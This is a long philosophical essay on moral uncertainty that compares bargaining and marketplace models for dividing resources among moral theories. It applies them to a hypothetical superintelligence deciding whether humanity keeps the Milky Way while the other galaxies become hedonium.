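The simplest case is Torn Up, from the 2025 paper. Jane wants to give away her fortune. On one theory she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and on the other she should support local soup kitchens. Suppose her credence is 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second, and each theory rates a dollar for its own cause five times as highly as a dollar for the other. If the theories share a scale and d percent of the money goes to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when d is 100, so Jane should give the soup kitchens nothing.

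In the marketplace, the first representative owns 60% of the money and spends it on deworming, while the second spends his 40% on soup kitchens. They have nothing to trade, because moving a dollar from one cause to the other makes one of them worse off. Jane therefore splits her money 60–40.

Splitting doesn't always work this well. In Procreation, the example with the fertility, contraception and malaria charities, each representative owns half of Jane's savings. We can use the paper's utilities to work out the outcome of each pair of choices. The total utilitarian value comes first in each cell.

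| | Anti-natalist funds contraception | Anti-natalist funds malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| **Total utilitarian funds fertility** | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| **Total utilitarian funds malaria nets** | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the anti-natalist does, the total utilitarian does better by funding fertility. By the same reasoning, the anti-natalist funds contraception, and together they waste the money. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because the group does worse when each party does the best it can alone. They can avoid this by contracting to buy only malaria nets, which is the Nash solution.

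This result depends on nearly equal credences. With the same utilities, Jane gives everything to malaria only if her credence in total utilitarianism is between about 0.455 and 0.545. At 0.6, the Nash solution gives about 12% of the money to fertility, and at 0.7 about 34%. Plant suggests that a representative with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with one who has £1, and instead let the poorer one cancel out a little of the richer one's spending. But if the money is divisible, both would gain by spending about £2.20 on malaria nets and the rest on fertility.

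The trading stage also has a flaw that the paper does not discuss. Every representative has equal weight in the Nash product, so splitting a theory into several representatives can change the outcome. Suppose Jane divides her total utilitarianism into ten versions, each with a credence of 0.05, that agree about everything relevant here. Their joint holdings are the same as before, but they now contribute ten factors to the product instead of one, and about 17% of the money moves from malaria to fertility. Using credences as the exponents would remove this effect, but credence would then count twice, in both the holdings and the weights.

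### Lottery tickets for choices that can't be split

Many moral choices are all or nothing, so a decision-maker can't divide them between theories in proportion to her credences. In one of the paper's cases, a trolley will kill two strangers unless she pushes George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. She has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which she should push him and 0.9 in one on which she must not.

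In such cases, each representative instead owns a ticket in the random dictator's lottery. Before the draw, the representatives can sign contracts about what each will do if he wins.

The paper shows how this works with a flooded mine that has ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. The decision-maker can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or block neither shaft and save six giraffes and twelve canaries. She is evenly split between Peter Singer's view, on which every animal counts equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Without a contract, Singer's representative would save the canaries and Kagan's the giraffes. The coin flip between these is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it. (The paper's table gives 16 and 8, which does not match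 its own animal counts but leads to the same contract.)

In George's case no contract would help both sides, so the lottery goes ahead and he has a one-in-ten chance of dying. One author finds this result plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive," so they offer a second version. In this version, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the representatives believe a lottery will decide, but the decision-maker actually does whatever had the greatest chance of happening. She therefore leaves George alone. The paper does not choose between the two versions.

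### A tenth of the universe

The galaxy model fits the marketplace easily if the universe is a divisible resource. This application and the results below are original work. With a credence of 0.1, H's representative starts with ten billion galaxies and needs only one of them for the human domain, which he can set up without asking anyone. A's representative fills the other 90 billion with hedonium.

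Humans would keep their galaxy even if the credence in theory H were far lower. At one in a billion, H's representative would own 100 galaxies, and he would own less than one only at a credence below one in 100 billion. The Nash bargain that measures gains from zero has the same limit, but there humans keep the galaxy because A's representative gives up so little compared with what he could lose. When each theory has its own resources, his losses are irrelevant, so a theory with a credence of 0.1 that demanded a full tenth of the universe would get that too.

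H's representative also has no reason to make threats in this negotiation, because he already has everything that matters on his theory.

All this assumes that the AI is dividing resources rather than choosing a single plan. Suppose the designers can only give it one goal, either hedonium everywhere or hedonium with a preserve. H's representative now has a lottery ticket instead of ten billion galaxies, and no trade would be acceptable to both sides. On the first version of the rule, humans have a one-in-ten chance of getting the galaxy. On the second, the AI adopts whichever goal was most likely to win the lottery, and humans get nothing. So the same theory, with the same credences, can guarantee humanity's survival or rule it out, depending on how someone describes the decision.

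Lloyd's rule for indivisible resources narrows this gap. He holds a separate lottery for each unit, so the result approaches a proportional split as the number of units grows. With a separate draw for each of 100 billion galaxies, the chance that H's representative wins none is a decimal point followed by more than four billion zeros. But the rule helps only if different galaxies can be used in different ways, and a single goal for the AI might not allow that.

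### Who gets the surplus?

H's representative has 9,999,999,999 galaxies more than he needs. A's representative would like them, and giving them up would be no loss according to theory H. But the Nash solution doesn't favor this transfer. H's representative already has everything he needs at the threat point, so every division that both sides would accept has a Nash product of zero.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar but smaller stalemate in a case they call Nets or Wheels. George (not the man from the trolley case) has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a malaria charity writes that the money could save a child's life. He mostly believes in common-sense morality, on which giving is admirable but optional. But he also gives some credence to Singer's view that people should give most of their wealth to strangers in desperate need.

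Donating is permissible on both views, while buying the car might be gravely wrong. Under expected choiceworthiness, even a small credence in Singer's view therefore pushes George to give up the car. The paper treats this result as too demanding. In its marketplace, Singer's representative donates his share and begs the common-sense representative to do the same. The common-sense representative is equally happy to donate his share or spend it on the car, and Singer's representative has nothing to offer him. The paper stipulates that both uses of the common-sense share are appropriate. If George's credence in Singer's view is 0.1, he may either give away a tenth of his savings and put the rest towards the car, or give away everything.

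By the same reasoning, H's representative may keep his ten billion galaxies or give up all but one. On theory A, the first choice is worth 0.9 and the second 0.99999999999. If each galaxy could hold 10⁴⁵ happy beings, as Häggström supposed, the second choice would make room for about 10⁵⁵ more. Theory H does not require him to give up the surplus galaxies, because it places no value on what happens in them. He could keep them and leave them empty, and the result would still count as appropriate.

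This seems hard to accept, and it fits poorly with the paper's view that Nash's conditions are plausible. Keeping the surplus and buying the car both violate one of those conditions, Pareto optimality. This isn't a formal contradiction, because Nash's theorem assumes that every party can gain from an agreement, and here one of them can't. Still, we would expect a method for finding good compromises to avoid pure waste.

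Lloyd's 2022 model does avoid it. The model replaces the Nash solution with Position Maximin, which first discards every outcome that is not Pareto optimal or that leaves some representative worse off than acting alone. From the rest, it picks the outcome that places the least satisfied representative as high as possible in their own ranking. Because Position Maximin needs only rankings, it also works for theories that don't fit the Nash formula, such as a human-protective theory that gives extra weight to the chance of extinction.

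In the galaxy model, the first step leaves only one possible division, in which humans get exactly one galaxy and A's representative gets the rest. Giving humans less would leave H's representative worse off than if it acted alone, and giving them more would be wasteful.

But the same rule would force George to donate everything, because that is the only Pareto optimal use of his money. This is the demanding conclusion that the 2025 paper was meant to avoid. Someone who wants George to keep his car and A's representative to get the surplus has to find a difference between the cases. One possible difference is that George wants the car, and common-sense morality lets him favour his own wishes, whereas nobody wants the spare galaxies. But people might well want more than one galaxy, and a theory that protects humans might let them pursue what they want. We would then have to decide whether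 permission to buy a car extends to permission to keep ten billion galaxies.

The stalemate also depends on who owns which galaxies, which the marketplace doesn't specify. The model treats all galaxies alike, but suppose that humans need the Milky Way in particular, because they already live there. If H's representative owns it, nothing changes. If A's representative owns it, H's representative starts with a utility of 0 and has a reason to trade. If he trades x galaxies for the Milky Way, he gains 1 and A's representative gains x − 1. The Nash product is highest when x is as large as possible, so he hands over everything he owns, and A's representative ends up with every galaxy except the Milky Way. Oddly, A's representative does better if he starts with the one galaxy that humans need than if he starts with a different one.

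### How long the domain lasts

The human domain is secure against bargaining but less so against learning. Plant asked whether representatives would ever agree to study moral philosophy. In his example, a philanthropist has credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in two theories and suspects that further study would bring both to 0.5. The representative of the theory at 0.6 would then lose a sixth of his resources, so he would oppose the study. (Plant mixes up the two representatives, but the problem is the same.) The example is not quite coherent, because a consistent reasoner who expected her credences to shift in a known direction would already have shifted them.

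Lloyd offers a solution. Suppose the decision-maker can pay an infallible oracle to reveal the true moral theory. Each representative is certain of their own theory, so each expects the oracle to confirm it. In Lloyd's example, a compromise is worth 900 to each representative and full control is worth 1,000, so both would pay up to 100 for the answer. An expected choiceworthiness calculation gives the same maximum price.

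In the galaxy case, A's representative expects to gain H's share by consulting the oracle. H's representative is just as confident in his own theory, so he sees no risk and doesn't object. Under any rule that avoids waste, they therefore consult it. By the decision-maker's own credences, there is then a 90% chance that theory A is true, H's share falls to zero, and humans lose the galaxy. Lloyd also thinks that shares should follow a person's current credences, so that her past beliefs don't govern her like a "dead hand." A human domain that rests on credence could therefore disappear even without an oracle, if the AI gradually became surer of theory A before it acted.

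H's representative agrees to the oracle only because the model makes him certain, while the decision-maker is uncertain. This is a problem for people who accept the result on the grounds that there is no reason to hedge against a theory known to be false.

### Why should credence confer ownership?

Since H's domain comes from its starting share, everything depends on whether credence should give a theory a share at all.

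Lloyd argues for this by analogy with economics. Every society has more demands on its resources than it can meet, and many societies respond with property rights and trade. The initial distribution can give each person a fair share, and voluntary trades then make both sides better off. The same system settles disputes about behaviour. For example, if someone knows embarrassing facts about you, you can pay him to sign a promise not to gossip. Lloyd thinks moral uncertainty is similar because a person in doubt feels different parts of herself pulling in different directions.

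The weak point is the idea that a theory can be owed a fair share. People have a claim to fair shares because they have lives to lead and it is bad for them to go without, but this reason doesn't apply to moral theories. If theory H is false, giving it less than a tenth of the universe wrongs nobody, and if it is true, what matters is whether humans get their galaxy, not whether the theory gets its share. Credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, and it takes a further argument to show that this likelihood entitles the theory to resources.

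We usually reject that step for uncertainty about facts. Someone who is 60% sure of rain takes a whole umbrella or none. Lloyd mentions research on savers who spread their money over whatever funds they are offered. Those offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, and those offered the reverse often put four-fifths in stocks. He accepts that this looks irrational, but says that his intuition about splitting donations survives reflection much better. He also says that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. A gambler who maximises expected value over thousands of rolls of a die will almost certainly come out ahead, because the luck evens out. Moral uncertainty does not even out, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of exactly the same type.

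Another objection is that if dividing resources in proportion to credence is the right response to moral uncertainty, a good method should produce that division as a result. The marketplace assumes it instead, so Torn Up can't do much to support the theory. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the proportional split follows from the Nash formula, at least when value rises linearly with money.

Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory builds in the proportional split as a default. They defend this by saying that the theory also explains when to depart from the default, which is whenever another division would suit all the representatives better. They claim other advantages too, including that the theory needs no common scale and that an improbable moral theory can't take over the whole budget. It also seems natural for a person who is 80% confident in a moral theory to give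 it 80% of her resources, while giving it 80% of the bargaining power is a much less familiar idea.

Lloyd adds that the derived version gives the wrong answer in many cases. In his square-root example, the health theory's representative dislikes risk and ends up with about half the budget, although his theory has a credence of 0.6. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share of the budget. It doesn't do so in the marketplace, because the representative already owns 60% of the budget.

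This is a reasonable defence for donors, many of whom do split their money. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention the funder Open Philanthropy, which divides its giving between worldviews. The defence is much weaker for dividing the universe. Few people intuitively think that a 10% credence in a human-protective theory should give it ten billion galaxies, and those who want to save the Milky Way usually argue that it is a tiny part of the total. The marketplace protects the galaxy, but not for that reason. A brief search found no published reply to the paper.

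Like the Nash formula, ownership ignores how large the stakes are on one theory compared with another. Lloyd defends this by arguing that such comparisons are probably meaningless. Suppose a unit of total happiness on total utilitarianism matters as much as a unit of average happiness on average utilitarianism. Raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness would then matter 12 billion times as much on the first theory as on the second. Other exchange rates give absurd results in other cases. If Lloyd is wrong and theories do share a scale, A's representative has a serious complaint about the ten billion galaxies. H's representative might have one too, if human extinction is far worse than the model allows.

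### Can an AI divide what nobody owns?

Jane already owns the fortune that is divided among her theories. Nobody owns the other galaxies, and an AI would not own them just because it could reach them. The marketplace explains how to divide a decision-maker's resources among her theories, but not how she came to have them.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can acquire unowned things simply by taking them. *Mine Alone?*, a paper on property rights, argues that no one can, because claiming a thing as private property also means claiming authority over everyone else, and such authority can't arise without social practices that support it. If this is right, neither an AI nor the company that built it could acquire a galaxy by getting there first, so neither would have galaxies to give to moral theories.

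It also matters whose credences set the shares. If an engineer's credence in theory H is 0.1, H's representative gets ten billion galaxies, and if it is zero, the representative gets none. That seems a strange way to settle humanity's future, even if the engineer has thought carefully. Public reason liberals hold that a state may act only in ways that it can justify to all reasonable people. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, by Barrett and Schmidt, combines this principle with theories of individual moral uncertainty. A division of the universe based on one person's credences would have trouble meeting this standard, because it would also bind people who reasonably hold other credences.

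If people rather than theories owned the reachable galaxies, and the roughly eight billion people alive today had equal shares, each would own about twelve. Humans would start with everything, and anyone who wanted hedonium would have to persuade them to give some of it up. If nobody owned the galaxies, the representatives would have no holdings to fall back on, and humanity's share would again depend on what would happen if the talks failed.

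## Trading across issues that matter differently to each theory

Representatives who own nothing may still be able to trade if they have more than one question to settle. Each can give way on the question that matters less under their theory in return for getting their way on the one that matters more.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes deals of this kind between people. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that fight global poverty. He doesn't believe animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither changes the other's mind, but Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the cause he cares about by giving up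 a small convenience.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, an independent senator who holds the balance of power may vote for several government bills in exchange for the one policy she cares about most. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped voters swap votes across state lines. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could agree to vote for Al Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. This gave Gore a vote where it might change the result, without hurting Nader. Nader was trying to win 5% of the national vote, which would have brought federal funding at the next election, so a vote in any state helped him equally.

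A single person can make a similar deal with herself. Plant imagines someone choosing between factory-farmed meat, which she would enjoy more, and a salad. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which eating the meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 in one on which both meals are permissible. Plant compares her situation to that of two friends, one who eats only vegan food and one who hardly minds. The easygoing friend agrees to vegan restaurants but chooses the bar next time. Similarly, the representative of the permissive theory could give way on dinner and ask for more charity work later.

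### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put numbers on a trade like this. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. Her credence is split equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and the four combinations have these values:

| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
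|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Under total utilitarianism, killing one person instead of letting two die is better by 1, and moving money from homeless support to extinction risk is better by 19. Under common-sense morality, the killing is worse by 19 and moving the money is worse by 1. The theories disagree about both choices, but each choice has high stakes under only one theory.

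Suppose the representatives first bargain only about the killing. With only two options, the Nash solution is again a lottery weighted by credence, here a fair coin flip. They then bargain about the money and flip another coin. The sizes of the stakes, 19 and 1, don't affect either result, because each theory has only one stake in each bargain. The two flips together have an expected value of 0 on both theories. They also leave a one in four chance that Jenny kills someone and gives the money to homeless people, an outcome worth −9 on both.

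If the representatives bargain about everything together, they can compare the two choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set the threat point at each theory's worst value on the Pareto frontier, which is −10 for both. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk then gains 19 on each theory, while each theory's favourite combination gains 20 on that theory and 0 on the other. The compromise wins easily, and both representatives get their way on the choice they care about more.

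With these numbers, the credences don't have to be equal for the compromise to win. It wins at any credence in total utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95, because a representative wins the issue he cares about more if the credence in his theory exceeds that issue's fraction of the total stakes on the other theory. The killing accounts for 1 of the 20 points at stake on total utilitarianism, so the representative of common-sense morality can prevent it if the credence in his theory is above 0.05.

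None of this requires a common scale, because the representatives compare the two choices only within each theory.

### The Milky Way and everything else

We can give the galaxy case the same structure. The two-issue model and its results are original work. The first issue is whether humans keep the Milky Way, and the second is whether the other galaxies become hedonium or humans decide what to do with them. Suppose again that, on theory H, humans need the Milky Way in particular. Keeping it is worth 1, and deciding what to do with the other galaxies is worth ε, a small number such as 0.01. The last column shows the probability of each combination if the representatives bargain over each issue separately, with an independent lottery for each.

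| Milky Way | Other galaxies | Utility on A | Utility on H | Chance if bargained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | Hedonium | 1 | 0 | 81% |
| Humans | Hedonium | 0.99999999999 | 1 | 9% |
| Hedonium | Human plans | 0.00000000001 | ε | 9% |
| Humans | Human plans | 0 | 1 + ε | 1% |

Separate bargains give humans a one-in-ten chance of keeping the galaxy and A's representative a one-in-ten chance of losing nearly everything, which is an average loss of ten billion galaxies. Both representatives would much rather have the preserve than these lotteries, but it comes about only 9% of the time. It is just as likely that humans lose their home while the rest of the universe follows human plans, which is terrible on both theories.

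When the representatives bargain about both issues together, they choose the preserve for certain. They do so even if the threat point comes from the Pareto frontier, a choice that gave humans only a tenth of a galaxy when nothing else was at stake. The human-run universe is now on the frontier, so A's representative could lose almost everything.

We can check the result by shifting a small probability t from the preserve to hedonium everywhere, which raises the utility on theory A by t × s and lowers the utility on theory H by t. The shift raises the Nash score only if (1 − p) × s/(1 − s) is larger than p, which simplifies to s > p. Humans therefore keep the whole galaxy whenever p exceeds s, as they did when gains were measured from zero. This is the rule from Jenny's case, since s is the Milky Way's fraction of the total stakes on theory A.

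A's representative keeps the other galaxies as long as ε is below (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 0.1. Humans would get a chance of controlling those galaxies only if, on theory H, that control mattered more than nine times as much as the Milky Way. At an ε of 18, they would get a 5% chance.

When the threat point is losing every issue, bargaining over the issues together can't leave either side worse off on average than separate lotteries. Suppose a theory has credence p, the most it could gain is v, and the bargain gives it u. Now move a small probability t from the agreement to that theory's favourite plan. Its gain rises by a fraction t × (v − u)/u, while the other theories' gains fall by at most a fraction t. The move would improve the score if p × (v − u)/u were greater than 1 − p, which simplifies to u being less than p × v. Since the agreement already has the highest score, u must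 be at least p × v, which is what separate lotteries would provide. In the galaxy model, bargaining gives A's representative 0.99999999999 instead of the 0.9 from separate lotteries, and H's representative 1 instead of about 0.1.

### A preference of any size

As with the slightly greedier version of theory H, any ε above zero gives humans the whole galaxy under the frontier rule. They get a tenth if ε is zero or slightly negative. It could be negative if, for example, theory H includes some modesty about how much of the universe people ought to control.

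| Threat point, with both issues bargained together | ε below zero | ε exactly zero | ε above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option | 1 galaxy | 1 galaxy | 1 galaxy |
| Worst on the Pareto frontier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Random dictator | 0.1 | Depends on how H's dictator breaks the tie | 1 |

Under the frontier rule, a representative can thus do better when he disagrees with the other representative. If both want the other galaxies to become hedonium, H's representative has nothing to offer in a trade and does badly. If he even slightly prefers that humans get those galaxies, he can give them up in return for the Milky Way.

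This is less strange in an ordinary trade, where a seller who barely wants what he owns can still get a high price for it if the buyer wants it badly. Ord points out that moral trade requires what he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, since otherwise she gains nothing from the trade. A's representative could similarly refuse to trade for galaxies that H's representative would have given up anyway, but if ε is above zero, H's representative would have kept them.

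But it is hard to see why the same reasoning should settle a moral question, since humans need the Milky Way just as much whether additional galaxies have a little value or none.

The table suggests that this is a reason to reject the threat point rather than to distrust bargaining about both issues together, because the worst-option rule gives humans the galaxy in every column. Under that rule, however, hopeless options can change the result. An outside default, such as nobody building anything, has neither problem.

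Separate bargains are also more sensitive to ε. When ε is exactly zero, H's representative doesn't mind if the other galaxies become hedonium, so they do. When ε is one in a trillion trillion, the representatives disagree, and a lottery gives humans a one-in-ten chance of controlling all of them. A's representative loses ten billion galaxies on average because of a preference that H's representative would hardly notice. In the joint bargain, he loses at most nine-tenths of one galaxy because of the same preference.

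### How much to settle at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see Jenny's case as a serious problem for their own model. They call a description of her situation that covers only one choice a small world, and one that covers both a grand world. Nobody can work with a description that covers every choice she will ever make. People have to decide one matter at a time, so a usable method should give roughly the same advice however someone divides up the decisions. The Nash bargain doesn't do this, which is one of their two main reasons for tentatively preferring expected choiceworthiness in the 2019 draft.

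Expected choiceworthiness passes the test if the numbers in Jenny's table share a scale. At equal credences, letting two die beats killing one by 9 on average, and reducing extinction risk beats homeless support by 9, so Jenny reaches the compromise even if she decides each issue separately. But she may have to construct the scale from the options in front of her, for example by rescaling the values so that each theory's best and worst options are equally far apart. If she rescales for each choice separately, the 19 and the 1 both become 1 and the theories tie on each issue, whereas the compromise wins again if she rescales for both choices together. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention in a note, citing unpublished work by Lloyd, that normalised versions of expected choiceworthiness also have a small-worlds problem. The objection therefore supports expected choiceworthiness only if its scale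 doesn't depend on how one describes the decision, and many philosophers doubt that such a scale exists.

There are still good reasons to prefer the grander description. Ord gives the example of two people who would achieve more by working together on Sunday afternoon, but each thinks helping with the other's project is slightly less valuable than working alone on their own. If the chance comes up every week, both do better by taking turns. For a single Sunday, they can flip a coin or agree on a side payment, such as a donation to the other person's favourite charity. In Ord's example, the side payment is better for both than the coin, and the other galaxies would serve as a very large side payment.

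But a bargain still needs a rule for how much to include, and Kaczmarek and colleagues propose one that they call decisionism. Under this rule, an agent's options in a situation are the plans she is able to decide on then. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as options in a single choice, let two die, and fund work on extinction risk. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that only people who know they are about to die can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their lives. Jenny can't do that, so the bargain doesn't cover such a plan.

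This seems sensible for people, though it leaves open how to tell what someone is able to decide. Kaczmarek and colleagues say only that any plausible definition of that ability would almost always lead to something smaller than the grandest world.

### An agent that can decide almost everything

A superintelligence might be another exception. If it can compare plans for the whole reachable universe and adopt one, then under decisionism it should bargain about the Milky Way and the other galaxies together. Humans would then keep the Milky Way. Adding more issues would hardly change this, because each one that matters on theory A makes the Milky Way a smaller part of the stakes on that theory.

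The AI doesn't need to be sure it will ever control the other galaxies. Suppose it has probability r of controlling them and otherwise will control only the Milky Way. The Milky Way then accounts for a fraction s/(s + r(1 − s)) of the expected stakes on theory A, and H's representative wins the Milky Way if p is larger than this fraction. When p is 0.1, r has to be more than about nine in 100 billion. An AI that had reached only one star system would presumably put r higher than that, so H's representative would still win the Milky Way as long as the AI's plan covered what it would do if it got further.

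However, decisionism makes humanity's share depend on the AI's planning ability. An AI that could plan only for the Milky Way would hold a lottery and probably convert the galaxy, while a more capable AI with the same credences would spare it. There would also be a lottery if designers put one AI in charge of the Milky Way and another in charge of everything else, because neither could settle both issues alone. To avoid it, they would have to trade with each other, as Victoria and Paul did. It is hard to believe that the case for protecting humans gets stronger when a single AI controls more.

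Humans could also lose most of their share if the AI bargains again later. Suppose it agrees to the preserve, spends a few billion years turning the other galaxies into hedonium, and then reconsiders. It can now decide only what to do with the Milky Way. H's representative has nothing left to trade, so a new bargain over this one issue gives humans a tenth of the galaxy or a one-in-ten chance of it. If the AI reconsidered three times and divided what was left each time, humans would end up with a thousandth of the galaxy, even if the AI's credences never changed.

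Jenny faces a small version of this problem if she decides about the killing on Monday and the money on Tuesday. By Tuesday she has already let the two people die, and common-sense morality's representative would do better to demand a coin flip about the money than to keep his promise. Ord notes that people who trade have the same difficulty, because they often can't check whether the other person is keeping the deal. He suggests occasional checks, or deposits that people lose if they break the agreement. Moral theories inside one mind can't post deposits, so their representatives need some other assurance that the agent will treat an old agreement as binding.

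One solution is to use the existing agreement as the threat point whenever the question comes up again. H's representative can then refuse any change, and the Milky Way stays as it is. But this adds a rule about keeping promises that decisionism doesn't contain, and it would also protect agreements based on badly mistaken credences. Another solution is to carry out the human part of the bargain first, in a way the AI can't easily undo.

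### What H's representative could buy

The preserve uses very little of the bargaining power that a credence of 0.1 provides. In the model so far, H's representative has no use for the rest, but a more realistic human-protective theory would probably include preferences about what happens outside the Milky Way. Its representative might want limits on how the other galaxies are used, a rule against reopening the agreement, or an empty region around the preserve to keep dangers away.

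Suppose a restriction takes away a fraction c of what the whole universe is worth to A's representative, and that on theory H the restriction is worth a fraction v of what the Milky Way is worth. Adding the restriction to the preserve raises the Nash score if p × v is greater than (1 − p) × c, at least when c and v are small. When p is 0.1, v must be more than nine times c.

| Restriction | Cost on theory A | Least it must be worth on theory H, compared with the Milky Way |
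|---|---|---|
| Leave one more galaxy unused | 1 in 100 billion | 9 in 100 billion |
| Leave a thousand galaxies around the preserve unused | 1 in 100 million | 9 in 100 million |
| A rule that lowers the value of all the hedonium by 1% | 1% | About 9% |
| A rule that halves the value of all the hedonium | 50% | 450% |

Safety measures therefore require only a very small concession. If an empty region of a thousand galaxies lowered the risk of losing the Milky Way by one in ten million, H's representative would get it. He could also insist on a second galaxy if he thought there was more than about a one in ten billion chance that humans would need it.

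Rules about the whole universe can reduce the value on theory A much more, because they apply to a hundred billion galaxies. For example, someone might want a rule that the minds in those galaxies have friendships and projects instead of pure pleasure. If that halved the value on theory A, the representatives would apply the rule to some of the galaxies only if it mattered at least four and a half times as much as the Milky Way on theory H. A theory that is mainly about protecting humans is unlikely to give distant minds that much weight. A ban on torture would sacrifice almost no value on theory A, since torture produces no pleasure and A's representative doesn't want to create any.

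If the representatives begin with their own resources, as in the marketplace, H's representative can trade galaxies for a restriction. He has almost ten billion to spare. A's representative starts with 90 billion, so if he received the spare ones too, he could accept any restriction that reduced the value of all his galaxies by up to about a tenth and be no worse off than before. This also ends the stalemate over H's surplus, which arose only because H's representative wanted nothing in return. As in the trade for the Milky Way, the Nash solution has him hand over all his spare galaxies, even for a restriction that A's representative would have accepted for one. He would do better to ask for everything he wants in a single deal.

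The bargain takes account only of theories that have representatives. Ord warns that a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only according to the people who make it. It could make things worse according to others, or according to the correct moral view if nobody holds it. He thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits as long as people of all views take part. In the two-theory model, though, only A and H are represented. Their representatives could agree on a preserve where people keep billions of animals in factory farms, because nothing in theory H counts against it and the whole galaxy is negligible on theory A. Only a representative of a theory that protects animals would ask for a rule against the farms, and would have to offer something in return.

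## Which theories would claim a human domain, and how much they would ask for

In the two-theory model, one galaxy satisfies theory H completely, and A's representative minds losing it no more than losing any other. Humanity's guarantee depends on both assumptions. A theory that protects people might require far more than a galaxy, and under an aggregative theory, losing one galaxy might be as bad as losing them all. The calculations below are original and vary these assumptions. Unless otherwise stated, they use the Nash bargain with gains measured from zero and a credence of 0.1 in the theory that protects humans.

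### What counts as high stakes

A theory whose only rule is that nobody may kill the people alive now covers very few resources. Häggström supposed that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ happy beings, or about 10³⁵ for each person alive today. If a life counts equally on both theories, theory A outweighs the rule by an enormous margin. By the rule's own standard, however, killing everyone is eight billion times as bad as a single murder.

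Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish stakes compared across theories, which require a common scale, from stakes within a theory, which depend on how much more important a choice is than a typical one by that theory's standards. The Nash bargain depends only on stakes within a theory, so the rule does well under it. If people need only the solar system, and each galaxy has 100 billion stars, A's representative gives up one part in 10²². The rule's representative gets what he wants at any credence above roughly one in 10²².

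But the representative of a theory that forbids killing wants less than H's representative does, because a rule against killing doesn't require that anyone have children. A's representative could leave today's eight billion people alone, offer them pleasant lives without children, and use the solar system after the last of them died. That would delay him by about a century. Only the representative of a theory that values humanity's continued existence would ask for a permanent domain.

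The rule might protect humans even less if it also covered digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if developers treat such minds the way they treat software today, they may keep erasing older ones to make room for newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. Suppose that erasing a mind counts as killing and that 10⁵⁶ digital minds would be erased. A representative who wanted as few killings as possible would then sacrifice all eight billion living people to reduce the erasures by one part in 10⁴⁶, because that would save ten billion digital minds.

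Relying on stakes within a theory does avoid an awkward choice of scale for comparing theories. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-term future, describes someone who is equally confident in three forms of utilitarianism. One sets no limit on how good or bad the future can be, one limits both, and one limits only how good it can be. A safe plan offers a 90% chance of a pleasant future of modest size. A bold plan offers a 70% chance of a nearly perfect future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The safe plan is far better if we set the scale so that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, but the bold plan is far better if we build the scale by comparing the views in pairs.

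The Nash bargain avoids that choice, but its threat point matters just as much here. Using the essay's figures and treating dystopia as the worst possible future, the bargain favors the safe plan if gains are measured from extinction and the bold plan if they are measured from dystopia.

Forethought also objects to scales that depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future has the same value on a limited and an unlimited theory, this discovery cuts the unlimited theory's weight in any fixed choice by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. The Nash bargain is similar. If the Milky Way were the only galaxy, humans would get a tenth of it. They get all of it only because there are so many other galaxies, although A's representative loses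 just as many happy beings by giving it up in either case. Anyone who finds the astronomical example absurd has a reason to distrust the bargain when it favours humanity.

### Theories that a small domain nearly satisfies

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency a super-beneficiary. If such beings already existed, simple utilitarianism would require us to give them everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. The paper compares three policies:

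| Policy | Share for humans | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 100% | No figure given | The best option |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 0% | The best option | No figure given |
| Compromise | 0.01% | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps over 90% of the best |

The human figure is so high because digital minds would create astronomical wealth, so even 0.01% of it would be many times what humanity has now. If the policies apply to the whole reachable universe, that share would be ten million galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom therefore find it attractive to make both extremes less likely in return for a better chance of the compromise. They think this makes sense as a hedge against moral error, as a reflection of moral pluralism, or as practical politics.

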